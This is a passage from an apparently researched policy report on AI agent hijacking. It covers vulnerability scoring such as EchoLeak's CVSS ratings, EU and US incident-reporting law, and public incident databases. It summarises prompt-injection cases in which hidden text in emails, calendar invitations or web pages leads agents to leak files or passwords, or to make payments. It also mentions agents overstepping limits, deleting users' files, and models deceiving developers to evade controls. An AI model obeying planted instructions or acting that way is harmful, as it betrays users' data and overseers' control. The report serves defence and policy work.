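The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, scored the same flaw at 7.5. It agreed with Microsoft about how easy the attack was, but judged that the scope was unchanged and no integrity was lost. Changing only the scope would raise the NVD's score to 8.6, and also adding a low loss of integrity would raise it to 9.3. EchoLeak's rating as "critical" or "high" therefore depended partly on whether the scorer regarded the user's documents as outside Copilot's security boundary. Either view is defensible, because Copilot is a separate program but has permission to read those documents.

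Microsoft's vector also recorded that exploit code was unproven and that an official fix existed. These temporary factors lower the score from 9.3 to 8.1, but the record displays the base score of 9.3.

For a similar flaw today, there might be no second opinion. NIST (2026) announced on 15 April that the NVD would stop routinely adding its own score when a CNA had already provided one. It also stopped trying to enrich every record, which means adding details such as severity scores and lists of affected products. CVE submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and NIST could not keep up even after enriching nearly 42,000 records in 2025. The Hacker News (2026) lists three groups that now get priority:

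- flaws in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities
- flaws in software that the US federal government uses
- flaws in software that meets a US executive order's definition of critical

A flaw in a widely used office assistant might qualify because the government uses the product. A flaw in a small open-source agent framework may not, especially since attacks on agents are hard to confirm, which makes the flaw unlikely to be added to the CISA catalogue. Anyone can email NIST to ask it to enrich a particular record, but NIST does so only as resources allow. Until NIST enriches the record, users have only the details that the CNA supplied, which may not include a score.

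### What the score leaves out

The formula doesn't directly measure how reliably an attack works, so an injection that works every time and one that works in 5% of attempts can both score 9.3. A scorer might reflect the lower rate by setting attack complexity to "high", which would reduce EchoLeak's score to 7.5. But that property has only two levels, so it cannot distinguish a 5% success rate from a 40% one.

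The formula accounts for autonomy only through whether an attack needs user interaction, so an assistant that sends a file without asking can get a higher score than one that needs the victim's click. The formula does not cover how many further steps the agent could take alone, or whether it could save the attacker's instruction to its memory and follow it again the next day.

"Privileges required," which is easy to misread, refers to the access an attacker needs before the attack, not the access the agent has. The agent's access affects the score through the losses the attack causes, but an assistant that can read one employee's confidential mail and one that can read the whole company's might both get "high" for confidentiality. Customers can adjust the score to their own circumstances, but they have to know what the agent can read and do the calculation themselves. If a company had kept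 Copilot away from sensitive files and therefore rated the confidentiality loss as low, EchoLeak's 9.3 would fall to 7.2 before the temporary factors are applied.

The newer CVSS 4.0 has a separate field for conditions that an attack depends on. Amazon marked such conditions as present for Kiro Web, perhaps because the attack needed particular models. Amazon scored the flaw at 8.8 under version 3.1 and 7.5 under version 4.0, so a comparison of two agent flaws should use scores from the same version.

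CVSS 4.0 may still underrate some threats to agents. In *SkillVetBench* (2026), a test of security risks in add-on skills, the skills that exposed data had an average score of only 1.84. The language model acting as judge still classed them as suspicious, because they contained instructions that could lead an agent to send data out. The judge could be wrong, but the disagreement suggests that a person should review a low score if the flaw depends on what an agent might do with a piece of text.

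OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, is developing an addition to CVSS for agents. *OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)* describes version 0.8, released for community review in March 2026. It adds factors for autonomy, the range of available tools, spread between agents, inconsistent behaviour and the ability of a compromised agent to change its own instructions or memory. These cover much of what CVSS omits. Inconsistent behaviour is difficult to score because a flaw that appears only sometimes is harder for defenders to detect but also less useful to an attacker who has one chance.

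GCVE also displays an EPSS value for each flaw, which estimates the chance that attackers will exploit it within the next 30 days. This automated forecast can mislead in another way. On 16 November 2026, EchoLeak's value was 7.2%, higher than that of about 94% of scored vulnerabilities, although Microsoft had announced 17 months earlier that it had fully fixed the flaw on its own servers. A security team that prioritized by EPSS would put EchoLeak near the top of its list even though the team had nothing to install.

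## Which authorities must be told, and when

A company whose agent leaks customers' data usually has to report the leak, but it rarely has to report the hijacking itself. Data protection law applies whatever caused the leak. Laws specific to AI mostly require a report only when there is serious harm, and the EU has postponed many of its own until December 2027 or later.

Suppose a retailer uses an AI agent to answer customers in the EU and the US. It bought the agent from a software company, which built it on a large AI developer's model. A stranger sends an enquiry with a hidden instruction, and the agent emails the stranger 4,000 customer records. The records contain names, email and home addresses, and order histories. About 2,500 of the customers live in the EU and 1,500 in the US. The retailer discovers the email at 9:00 on a Monday.

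### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the AI Act's main reporting rule applies to providers of high-risk AI systems. A provider is the company that puts the system on the market, here the software company. High-risk systems include tools that rank job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. An agent that only answers questions about orders is probably not high-risk, though it might be if it also decided who could buy on credit.

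Even for a high-risk system, the duty depends on harm. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) quotes the definition in Article 3(49), under which an incident or malfunction is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of EU obligations intended to protect fundamental rights
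- serious harm to property or the environment

The leak could plausibly count as an infringement of fundamental rights, because the EU's Charter protects personal data. But the draft includes only infringements that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale". It gives no numerical threshold, so it is unclear whether 4,000 records would be enough. Most of its examples involve discrimination, but one concerns an insurance tool that infers customers' genetic risks from pharmacy purchases without their consent.

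The hijacking fits the draft's idea of a malfunction, which includes unexpected system behaviour. The provider must also show that the harm would probably not have happened without the malfunction. Replaying the incident with and without the planted message could give good evidence of what caused the malfunction, but the provider doesn't have to finish the replays before reporting. It must report as soon as it has established a reasonable likelihood of a causal link, and no later than 15 days after it, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which harms the collective interests of people in several EU countries.

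Article 73 doesn't list what a report must contain, but it allows an incomplete first report. The European Commission released a reporting template with its draft guidance (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The final guidance was due by 2 August 2025 but does not seem to be public yet.

Reports normally go to the authority of the country where the incident occurred. If the same company developed both the agent and the model, most reports would go to the Commission's AI Office instead.

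Article 73 also requires a provider to inform the authorities before it carries out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. The draft's examples include software updates, configuration changes and modified log files. The software company should therefore copy the agent's settings, memory and logs and run its tests on the copy. If it needs to install a fix urgently, it can send a short initial report first.

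### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

Pustozerova and colleagues note that Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026. However, a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postpones the rules on which systems are high-risk and what their providers and deployers must do. These rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight.

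Article 73 was not postponed, but it probably binds almost nobody yet, because only providers of high-risk systems have to report and the rules that define those systems do not yet apply. The amended transitional rule supports this reading, because it applies the Act to high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. An agent launched in 2026 could therefore remain exempt in 2028 if its design stayed much the same. Providers of agents intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

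Software companies often replace the model behind an agent. Whether this counts as a significant design change could determine how many existing agents the reporting duty ever covers.

### Six months of logs

The same postponement delays the Act's logging duties. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. Until these duties apply, the Act does not require the retailer to keep any record of what its agent read.

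Once the duties apply, OpenAI's 30-day default for keeping compliance logs will be too short for high-risk systems. Copilot's standard 180 days will also fall slightly short of the required six calendar months, which contain 181 to 184 days.

A company could meet the minimum and still be unable to explain a hijacking. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the articles do not specify fields for tool calls, changes to memory or delegation between agents. They also warn that an attacker's gradual compromise of an agent may go unnoticed for six months. If a planted message altered an agent's memory in January and the agent acted on it in September, the company could lawfully have deleted the January log in July.

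### The code for general-purpose models

The underlying model's developer may have a separate duty to report. Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Commitment 9 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) describes how signatories will do this. Signing is voluntary, but according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission accepts the code as an adequate way to show compliance.

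| If the model's involvement led to | Initial report within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The five-day limit could cover the retailer's case if a leak of 4,000 records is a serious enough breach. Unlike Article 73, the code does not require the agent to be a high-risk system.

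The deadline runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved, and the developer might never learn this. It may see that the model asked to send an email but not know that the recipient was a stranger. The code therefore commits each signatory to check media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to tell users and other companies how to report incidents to it.

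The initial report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the available evidence, the company's response and any action the company recommends to the authorities. The company updates the report at least every four weeks and submits a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report adds a root cause analysis, including "the inputs used" and any safeguards that failed. In a hijacking, those inputs include the planted message. A developer that stored nothing under a zero-retention agreement would have to get the message from the retailer or the software company.

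Signatories keep this documentation for at least five years, but that does not help if nobody saved the session. According to act legal, the Commission wants companies to track information before an incident because it is easily lost. The Commission published a reporting template on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. Filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal is unsure whether this will hold in practice.

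### GDPR

The leak of EU customers' records falls under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). A personal data breach under Article 33 is a breach of security that leads to, among other things, the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data. The definition applies whether the attacker deceived an AI agent or an employee.

The retailer has to report because it is the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. It must notify its data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. A stranger who deliberately obtained names, addresses and order histories could use them for convincing scams, so the exception probably doesn't apply. If the retailer was reasonably certain of the leak when it found the email on Monday, the deadline is 9:00 on Thursday.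 If the software company discovers the leak first, it must tell the retailer without undue delay.

The notification must describe:

- the nature of the breach, with the approximate numbers of people and records
- a contact point for further information
- the likely consequences
- the measures the retailer has taken or plans to take

The retailer can provide this information in stages. It must also tell the customers if the breach is likely to put them at high risk. High risk would be more likely if, for example, the orders revealed a medical condition.

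The retailer could complete all four items without knowing why its agent sent the email. If the retailer describes the breach as an unauthorised disclosure by email, the authority may never learn that an injection was involved. Breach statistics are therefore a poor guide to the number of hijackings.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring notification only for high-risk breaches. Companies should check whether these changes have taken effect before relying on either deadline.

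### Exploited flaws under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act regulates the security of hardware and software products sold in the EU. Most of it applies from 11 December 2027, but its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 and also cover products already on the market.

The duty falls on the manufacturer, which in this case is the software company. It must report an "actively exploited vulnerability" when it has reliable evidence that a malicious actor used a flaw in its product without the system owner's permission. The report goes to a national cybersecurity response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in three stages:

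- an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation
- a fuller notification within 72 hours, describing the product, the flaw, the attack and the measures available to users
- a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available

The manufacturer must also inform affected users. If Microsoft had learned that an attacker was using a flaw in a covered product, it would have had to tell its customers more than the short EchoLeak advisory contained. Microsoft probably would not have had to report EchoLeak, because the Act's recitals exclude flaws that researchers find through good-faith testing.

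Whether the Act covers a hosted agent depends on how the company supplies it. The Act covers software products and any remote processing that the manufacturer is responsible for and that the product needs to perform its functions. This would normally include a coding agent that developers install, along with its cloud component, but generally not a service that people use only through a website. If the retailer's agent runs entirely on the software company's servers, the company may therefore have no duty to report under this Act, although it would have to report the same flaw in an installed product to the authorities within a day.

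Some hosted services and their customers fall under a different law, the NIS2 Directive, which covers sectors such as energy, transport and digital infrastructure. According to the Commission's draft guidance, NIS2 requires an early warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and a final report within one month of the notification. NIS2 includes incidents "capable of causing" severe disruption, so an organisation may have to report an incident before any disruption occurs. Financial companies report major technology incidents under the Digital Operational Resilience Act.

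### US breach laws

All 50 US states require companies to notify residents of certain data breaches, but most of these laws cover fewer kinds of data than the GDPR. They typically cover a name combined with something sensitive, such as a social security number, a driver's licence number, medical information or a payment card number with its security code. Many also cover an email address with its password.

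The 1,500 American customers might therefore have no right to a notice, because state laws usually don't cover names, addresses and order histories alone. If the records had included passwords, the retailer would have had to check the law of each state where those customers live. Some states require a notice only if someone acquired the data, while others require one if someone merely accessed it, and some waive the notice if harm is unlikely.

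In California, the company that owns the data must notify residents within 30 days of discovering the breach. The notice must explain what happened, what information was involved, what the company is doing and what the recipient can do. If the breach affects more than 500 Californians, the company must also send a sample of the notice to the state's attorney general. New York also sets a 30-day limit. As with the GDPR, a company can usually comply without identifying the injection.

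A company listed on a US stock exchange may also have to tell investors. Under federal securities rules, it generally has four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident after deciding it is material. A leak of 4,000 order histories probably isn't material.

### California, New York and federal rules

Two state laws require reports about AI specifically, but the retailer's leak is far below their thresholds. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

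A critical safety incident involves one of the following:

- death or injury after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights
- death or injury because the developer lost control of a model
- harm from a catastrophic risk, such as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
- a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

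The report must include the date, a plain description of the event, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. Most hijackings will not qualify, but one could if, for instance, the agent carried out a cyberattack that shut down hospitals.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. Its definition of such an incident largely follows California's, so the retailer's case would also fall outside this law. Neither law requires anything of the retailer or the software company unless they develop frontier models themselves.

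The federal Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, passed in 2022, requires companies to report only once CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline and moved its target to May 2026, so a company should check the rule's status before assuming it has no duty to report. Under the 2024 proposal, larger companies in 16 sectors would have 72 hours to report a substantial cyber incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. The proposal would cover a substantial loss of confidentiality whether or not AI was involved.

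### If the agent obeyed but nobody was harmed

Now suppose the agent obeyed the planted message and sent the email, but the retailer's mail server blocked it because the attachment was too large. The agent was still hijacked, but no records left the company.

| Law | When the records leaked | When the server blocked the email | What triggers the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Retailer reports within 72 hours | Probably no report | A personal data breach |
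| US state breach laws | Probably no notice for these records; a notice if they included passwords | No notice | Exposure of specified personal data |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Software company sends a warning within 24 hours if the Act covers the product | Probably the same | Malicious use of a product's flaw |
| AI Act, Article 73 | No report, because the agent is probably not high-risk and the rules are postponed | No report | Serious harm |
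| Code for general-purpose models | Model developer possibly reports within 5 or 15 days | No report of its own | A serious breach or other serious harm |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | No report | No report | Mainly death, injury or catastrophic harm |

Probably only the Cyber Resilience Act would treat the two cases alike, and it may not cover the agent. Under the code, signatories include a near miss in a report only if it seems connected to a serious incident, so they would tell the AI Office about the blocked email only if a similar message later did real damage.

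### Whether compromise should be enough

Pustozerova and colleagues point out that Article 73 requires reports of harm, not of compromise, so most hijackings will fall outside it. A rule based on compromise would require a report once a company knew that an attacker had made its agent act, even if the action did no damage.

Such a rule would suit hijackings because the harm may take months to appear, and the evidence can disappear within 30 days. It could also warn other companies. If the software company supplies the same agent to 200 retailers, the blocked email is useful evidence about all of them, and another retailer may have no attachment limit. The Commission's draft lists an early warning system for harmful patterns among the aims of Article 73, but a rule that requires reports only after serious harm will miss the patterns that come before it. Ezell and colleagues note that aviation,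 healthcare and industrial operations collect reports of near misses as well as accidents, so that investigators can look for common causes.

The main objection is that regulators would receive too many reports. The Commission makes this argument in its draft, defending the focus on serious incidents as a way to filter out reports that need no action from authorities. The number of reports depends on which event triggers one. In the earlier invented example of planted pages, a duty to report every time an agent read hostile text would produce 500,000 reports a month and overwhelm any authority. A duty to report known hijackings would produce no more than 500, and probably far fewer.

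Companies would also face the harder problem of distinguishing hijackings from the ordinary errors that agents make without any injection. A cautious company might report many such errors, while one that kept poor logs could truthfully claim to know of no hijackings. The rule could therefore discourage companies from looking for hijackings. Pustozerova and colleagues also warn that someone could attack a company just to force it to disclose confidential information in a report, and more reports would give attackers more opportunities to do this.

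EU aviation rules, cited by Pustozerova and colleagues, offer a partial model by combining mandatory and voluntary reporting with protection from punishment and the removal of identifying details. A similar rule for agents could require a short confidential report when third-party text made an agent use someone's data, money or credentials against their wishes. Companies could submit monthly totals for other incidents. The rule would also need to set minimum logging requirements, so that a company could not avoid reporting by keeping no records.

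Regulators can use the Cyber Resilience Act to test the objection about the volume of reports, because the Act's threshold for reporting is already close to compromise. If ENISA published how many of the reports it has received since September 2026 involved AI agents, regulators could estimate the workload from real cases.

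## Recording the incident in public databases

Authorities don't usually publish the reports they receive, so anyone who wants to compare hijackings has to rely on public databases. These are useful for finding accounts of a case, but they can't show how often hijackings happen and rarely explain why one happened. Some entries also present a researcher's demonstration as if it were an attack. Only two of the seven sampled entries described below identified real victims.

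### How an event gets into a database

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public archive with human editors. Anyone can submit a source, such as a news article, a court filing or a company's post-mortem. Each source counts as one report, and all reports about the same event go under one numbered incident. The database had 6,173 reports by May 2026, according to *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026). It had far fewer incidents, because many have several reports.

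Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, set out the current rules. Before creating an incident, an editor asks:

- Is there a specific event?
- Is there an identifiable AI system?
- Did that system help cause the harm?
- Was there actual harm, or a credible near miss?
- Does at least one source support the essential facts?

The editor judges the cause by considering whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. If the retailer whose agent leaked 4,000 customer records published a notice that mentioned only an "unauthorised disclosure by email", an editor would have no reason to think AI was involved, so the leak would stay out of the database.

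The AIID normally classifies unexploited flaws and most demonstrations by researchers as "issues", which it records separately from incidents. A near miss can be an incident only if something outside the AI system prevented the harm. If the retailer's mail server blocked the email because the attachment was too large, the event would probably qualify. If an employee refused the agent's request for approval, an editor could decide either way, because the approval step is a built-in safeguard but the employee is not part of the system.

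The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software instead of editors. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process:

1. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event.
2. A small language model filters out AI-related events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
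3. The models classify each article separately. If the articles disagree, the event gets the most common label.
4. Another model writes the title, summary and other details from three of the articles.

The OECD does not verify the articles and is still developing a way for people to submit incidents directly. Its methodology gives two figures for the monitor's output, about 10 and about 30 new entries a day, which would be roughly 3,700 or 11,000 a year. The AIID took eight years to collect its 6,173 reports.

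MITRE, the nonprofit that operates the CVE programme, runs a more private scheme, whose website opened in September 2024. Anyone can submit an incident, but only a community of trusted contributors receives the anonymised data, so outsiders can't tell how many of the reports concern hijackings. Organisations that submit information become members of this community, according to IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident sharing initiative* (2024).

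MITRE also publishes case studies in ATLAS, its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) describes the case studies as based on real attacks or realistic red-team exercises. Readers therefore need to check which kind a case study is before counting it as a real attack.

| Collection | What it accepts | What it records | Who can read it |
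|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Public accounts of a specific event with harm or a near miss | Date, description, developer, deployer, harmed parties, systems involved, sources | Everyone |
| OECD monitor | News that language models classify as an incident or a hazard | Summary, country, industry, severity, type of harm, people affected | Everyone |
| MITRE sharing scheme | Incidents that anyone submits | AI components, affected system and users, attacker, how the victim detected the incident | Trusted contributors |
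| MITRE ATLAS | Real attacks and realistic exercises | An account of the attack and the techniques it used | Everyone |

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), which Pustozerova and colleagues mention alongside the AIID and ATLAS, is organised around weaknesses in AI systems. It would be a good place to record the flaw in the mail assistant in the car-park example, but less suitable for recording that a particular firm lost a file.

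### Demonstrations labelled as incidents

The OECD's definition of an incident requires harm, so a researcher's demonstration on a test account is only a hazard. But the OECD's monitor gives the label "incident" to at least three entries about flaws that researchers found.

The monitor's entry on Copilot Studio, OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks*, also covers a similar flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce. The entry's label is based on the claim that attackers had exploited both flaws, but Microsoft denies that the Copilot Studio flaw was exploited.

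OECD's *Zero-Click Prompt Injection in Perplexity's Comet AI Browser Enables Credential Theft* describes how malicious calendar invitations could hijack a browser agent. Researchers at Zenity Labs found that the hijacked agent could then give away local files and saved passwords. The entry justifies its classification partly by saying that the exploit "was demonstrated". It claims "direct harm", but in the same sentence it calls the theft of passwords and files "potential".

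The third entry, OECD's *GrafanaGhost AI Vulnerability Enables Silent Data Exfiltration*, covers a flaw in Grafana, a tool for monitoring software. The reason given is that the news article confirmed "the realized harm rather than a potential risk". But the entry's summary describes only what attackers could do with the flaw.

None of the three entries names an attacker or a victim. To find out whether either existed, a reader would have to read the researchers' reports and check whose accounts and data they used.

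The OECD's "hazard" category covers exposure without harm, so a working attack on a live product belongs there if it exposed customers but didn't harm them. The stronger labels are probably mistakes by the software. A language model wrote the explanations, and the OECD warns on each entry that the information does not represent its official views.

The monitor's voting rule can't correct this kind of mistake if all the articles share it. Three news sites that rewrite one security firm's press release count as three votes. The monitor can also miss late corrections, because it collects articles for only four days and writes the summary when it adds the event. If a vendor announced on the sixth day that nobody had exploited the flaw, the original summary would probably stay the same. The OECD acknowledges that the monitor is likely to treat late articles as a separate event, so the correction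 could produce a second entry.

These labels affect research. Pustozerova and colleagues use the monitor's data to chart AI incidents over time, including how many involved agents and how many involved a flaw with a CVE ID. If the monitor counts demonstrations as incidents, the total will rise when researchers publish more flaws, even if attackers do nothing new.

### The AIID's entry on Cline

Entry 1680 in the AI Incident Database, which covers the compromise of Cline, is more carefully worded. It uses "reportedly" for the claim that an unknown actor obtained credentials through prompt injection, which investigators have only inferred. It states without qualification that an unauthorised release installed OpenClaw, which Cline confirmed. It attributes to Cline the statement that there was no evidence user data was exposed.

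The entry links to five reports, two of them published by Cline, and names Daniel Atherton as the editor. Readers can therefore check the description against its sources and see who wrote it.

The entry's date could still mislead an investigator. The database uses the date of the harmful event where possible, so it dates the incident to 17 February, when the unauthorised release appeared. Someone had planted the injection almost three weeks earlier, on 28 January. An investigator who collected logs only from the date in the database would miss the hijacking.

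### Seven entries about injected content

A small sample of seven entries shows how much these entries establish. Three are the OECD monitor entries above, and two more from that monitor turned up in a web search for prompt injection incidents. The other two are the only ones among 40 entries on the AI Incident Database's *AI agent system developers* page whose titles describe outside text steering an agent.

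Another OECD entry, *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026), describes a flaw that the security firm Varonis found. An attacker could use a specially written link to make Copilot leak a user's data. Microsoft fixed the flaw in August.

The other, OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), describes two campaigns that Zscaler found. Its summary says hidden instructions caused agents to make unauthorised payments, "resulting in financial losses", but gives no amount and identifies no victim. A news report from the same month described only hidden text meant to steer agents into paying, so the monitor may have recorded an attempt as a loss.

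AIID entry 1556 reports that someone on X used a Morse code message to make a trading bot linked to the chatbot Grok transfer $200,000 in cryptocurrency tokens. Token holders are among the harmed parties. The case is borderline because the attacker may have addressed the system directly instead of planting text for it to find.

The table sorts the entries by the furthest of five states that each one gives evidence for: a flaw exists, content was planted, an agent read it, an agent obeyed it, or harm resulted.

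| Entry | Furthest state supported | Real victim identified? |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot Studio and Agentforce (OECD) | Obeyed, apparently only in researchers' tests | No |
| Comet (OECD) | Obeyed, apparently only in researchers' tests | No |
| Grafana (OECD) | Flaw | No |
| Varonis's Copilot flaw (OECD) | Flaw | No |
| Payments by agents (OECD) | Planted content; the summary also claims losses | No |
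| Trading bot, 1556 (AIID) | Harm | Yes, as a group |
| Cline, 1680 (AIID) | Harm, though the hijacking itself is inferred | Yes |

Two of the seven entries therefore document real victims, and of those two, only the trading bot entry does not rely on an inferred hijacking. These proportions do not apply to the databases as a whole, because the sample is small and not random. Three of the OECD entries were chosen because they presented researchers' findings as incidents. The AIID screens out most demonstrations, so its entries were more likely to have victims.

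The other 38 AIID entries mostly describe agents that overstepped their limits during security tests, agents that deleted users' files, and criminals who used agents as tools. Sorting by title could have missed a hijacking among them. One entry about a coding agent that caused an outage lists "third-party AI agent rule packs" among the systems involved, so outside text may have contributed.

The titles are also a poor guide to how strong the evidence is. Of the 40, 39 contain "reportedly" or "allegedly", including those about events that the companies themselves disclosed. The AIID avoids overstating claims this way, but readers have to open the sources to find out which are well supported.

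### What the databases can and cannot support

The databases are most useful for finding sources. Entry 1680 leads to Khan's account of the flaw, alerts from two security firms, and Cline's advisory and post-mortem. Finding related cases is harder. The page's automatic list of similar incidents includes a copyright dispute and complaints about stereotypes in generated images and about climate misinformation on YouTube. Searching for a particular product or type of system will probably work better.

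The AIID lists the three test break-ins that Anthropic reported in July as separate incidents with 16 reports each, while the trading bot incident has two. This difference reflects press interest more than the severity or frequency of hijackings.

Atherton and McGregor warn against using the AIID's counts as safety rates. The database is likely to overrepresent English-language news, well-known companies and spectacular events, and to underrepresent harm inside private organisations, which would include many hijackings. Its totals for a company or type of system can also change when editors merge duplicate names, even if no new incident has occurred.

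A rate also requires a measure of exposure. McGregor gives the example of self-driving cars, which can become safer per mile while total harm rises because companies put more of them on the road. For hijackings, a useful measure of exposure would be the number of agent sessions that read third-party text.

Suppose that entries about hijackings double in a year while the number of these sessions quadruples. The table shows how the conclusion depends on the share of hijackings that become public.

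| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Entries in the database | 10 | 20 |
| Sessions that read third-party text | 1 billion | 4 billion |
| Entries per billion sessions | 10 | 5 |
| Share of hijackings that become public | 2% | 0.5% |
| Actual hijackings | 500 | 4,000 |
| Actual hijackings per billion sessions | 500 | 1,000 |

The risk per session has doubled, but it appears to have halved in the database entries because a smaller share of hijackings became public. No public database records either the number of sessions or the share of hijackings that becomes public.

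Causes are also difficult to study, because neither the AIID nor the OECD's monitor has a field for tool calls, the agent's context or the exact model version. Entry 1680 lists "Claude" and "Claude Code" among the systems involved, but doesn't specify which version of Claude the triage agent was running. Atherton and McGregor caution that a product can change substantially while keeping the same name, so a reader can't tell whether the current version would make the same mistake. The linked sources may contain some of this information.

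### Confidential reporting on aviation's model

Companies hold most of the missing evidence and have little reason to publish it. Aviation has dealt with a similar problem through confidential reporting. In the US, for example, pilots can report safety problems to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes identifying details and shares the reports so that the airline industry can learn from them.

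Turri (2026), in *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, proposes a similar channel for AI, which would remove identifying details so that engineers and whistleblowers could describe failures without fear of repercussions. Turri also suggests a mandatory database under federal oversight, with first-hand reports that officials could investigate. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise recommends combining mandatory and voluntary reports.

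NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a presentation from a May workshop, defines incident reporting as formally notifying an authority, and information sharing as a continuing exchange among companies, researchers, governments and civil society. A company whose agent has been hijacked could use information sharing to warn other companies that use the same product. Those companies would need the hostile text, the product version and the agent's permissions, but not the victim's name.

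MITRE's scheme already partly follows this model. Colter and colleagues compare it with ASIAS, a programme for sharing aviation safety data. But a voluntary scheme can share only what its members choose to submit, and there are three main objections to relying on one.

The first concerns incentives, since a company that documents a failure may be creating evidence for a lawsuit against itself. McGregor argues that this conflict makes accidents and malfunctions politically difficult to collect, whereas companies already work together on security problems. This is encouraging for hijackings, because an outside attacker causes them and the victims share an interest in stopping the attacker, but a vendor whose product obeyed the attacker still has a reason to keep quiet. Offering membership in return for a submission helps, but a company could join by reporting something trivial and withhold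 its serious incidents. McGregor suggests that governments also have a reason to collect failures because they use so many AI systems, so they could start with incidents involving their own agents.

Companies also worry about trade secrets, because a full record of a hijacking can contain the system prompt, internal documents and details of how the company built its agent. Pustozerova and colleagues note that fear of exposing intellectual property can lead to under-reporting, and cite the lack of verification under the Biological Weapons Convention as an example. They suggest adjusting the amount of detail to whether a report is for the public, for reproducing the incident or for a court. For standard reports, they prefer fixed categories to free text, with each category broad enough to include several incidents.

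Broad categories protect companies but make the reports less useful. Another company that reads "prompt injection by email" learns what kind of attack to expect, but it can't search its mailboxes for the message without knowing some of the text.

The third objection is that readers may work out who filed a report. Even with the company's name removed, the hostile email may identify it by mentioning one of its projects or customers. Publishing only totals is safer, but Pustozerova and colleagues warn that someone could file false reports to extract information from them. Suppose a scheme publishes a category only when it contains at least five reports, and a company files four false reports about hijacked agents at insurers in a small country. If the category then appears, the company knows that somebody else has filed at least one report in it. If only two of its competitors use agents, it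 has a good chance of guessing which one filed it. Checking the identity of everyone who files a report would make this harder, but the scheme would then have to keep those identities secret.

Aviation is also an imperfect model. According to the AI Incident Database, aviation has clear definitions, while people still disagree about what counts as AI. Turri notes that AI systems' behaviour depends heavily on where and how people use them, so a lesson from one company's agent may not apply to another's. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) suggests that cybersecurity may be the most relevant precedent.

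A combination of the two is probably best for hijackings. Verified members could quickly receive the hostile text and the affected product versions, as security teams already do with other threats, while the public received broad totals. The scheme would also need to protect people who report their own mistakes, as aviation does, because the employee who gave an agent too many permissions is often the person who can best explain what happened.

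## What agent frameworks would need to keep

To explain a hijacking, an investigator needs to know what the model read at each step, what the agent did next and whose access it used. Two published lists of evidence cover most of this. Combined, they suggest a record with eight fields for every step. A framework can store this record in little space if it saves repeated text only once. It is harder to make the record trustworthy, and to keep it long enough without building up an archive of other people's private messages.

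### Two published lists

Ezell and colleagues drew up the first list in 2025, from the information needed to test each possible cause of an incident. It has 18 items:

- seven from activity logs: system prompts, user prompts, outside information, logs of the software around the model, reasoning traces, the model's responses and actions, and details such as timestamps
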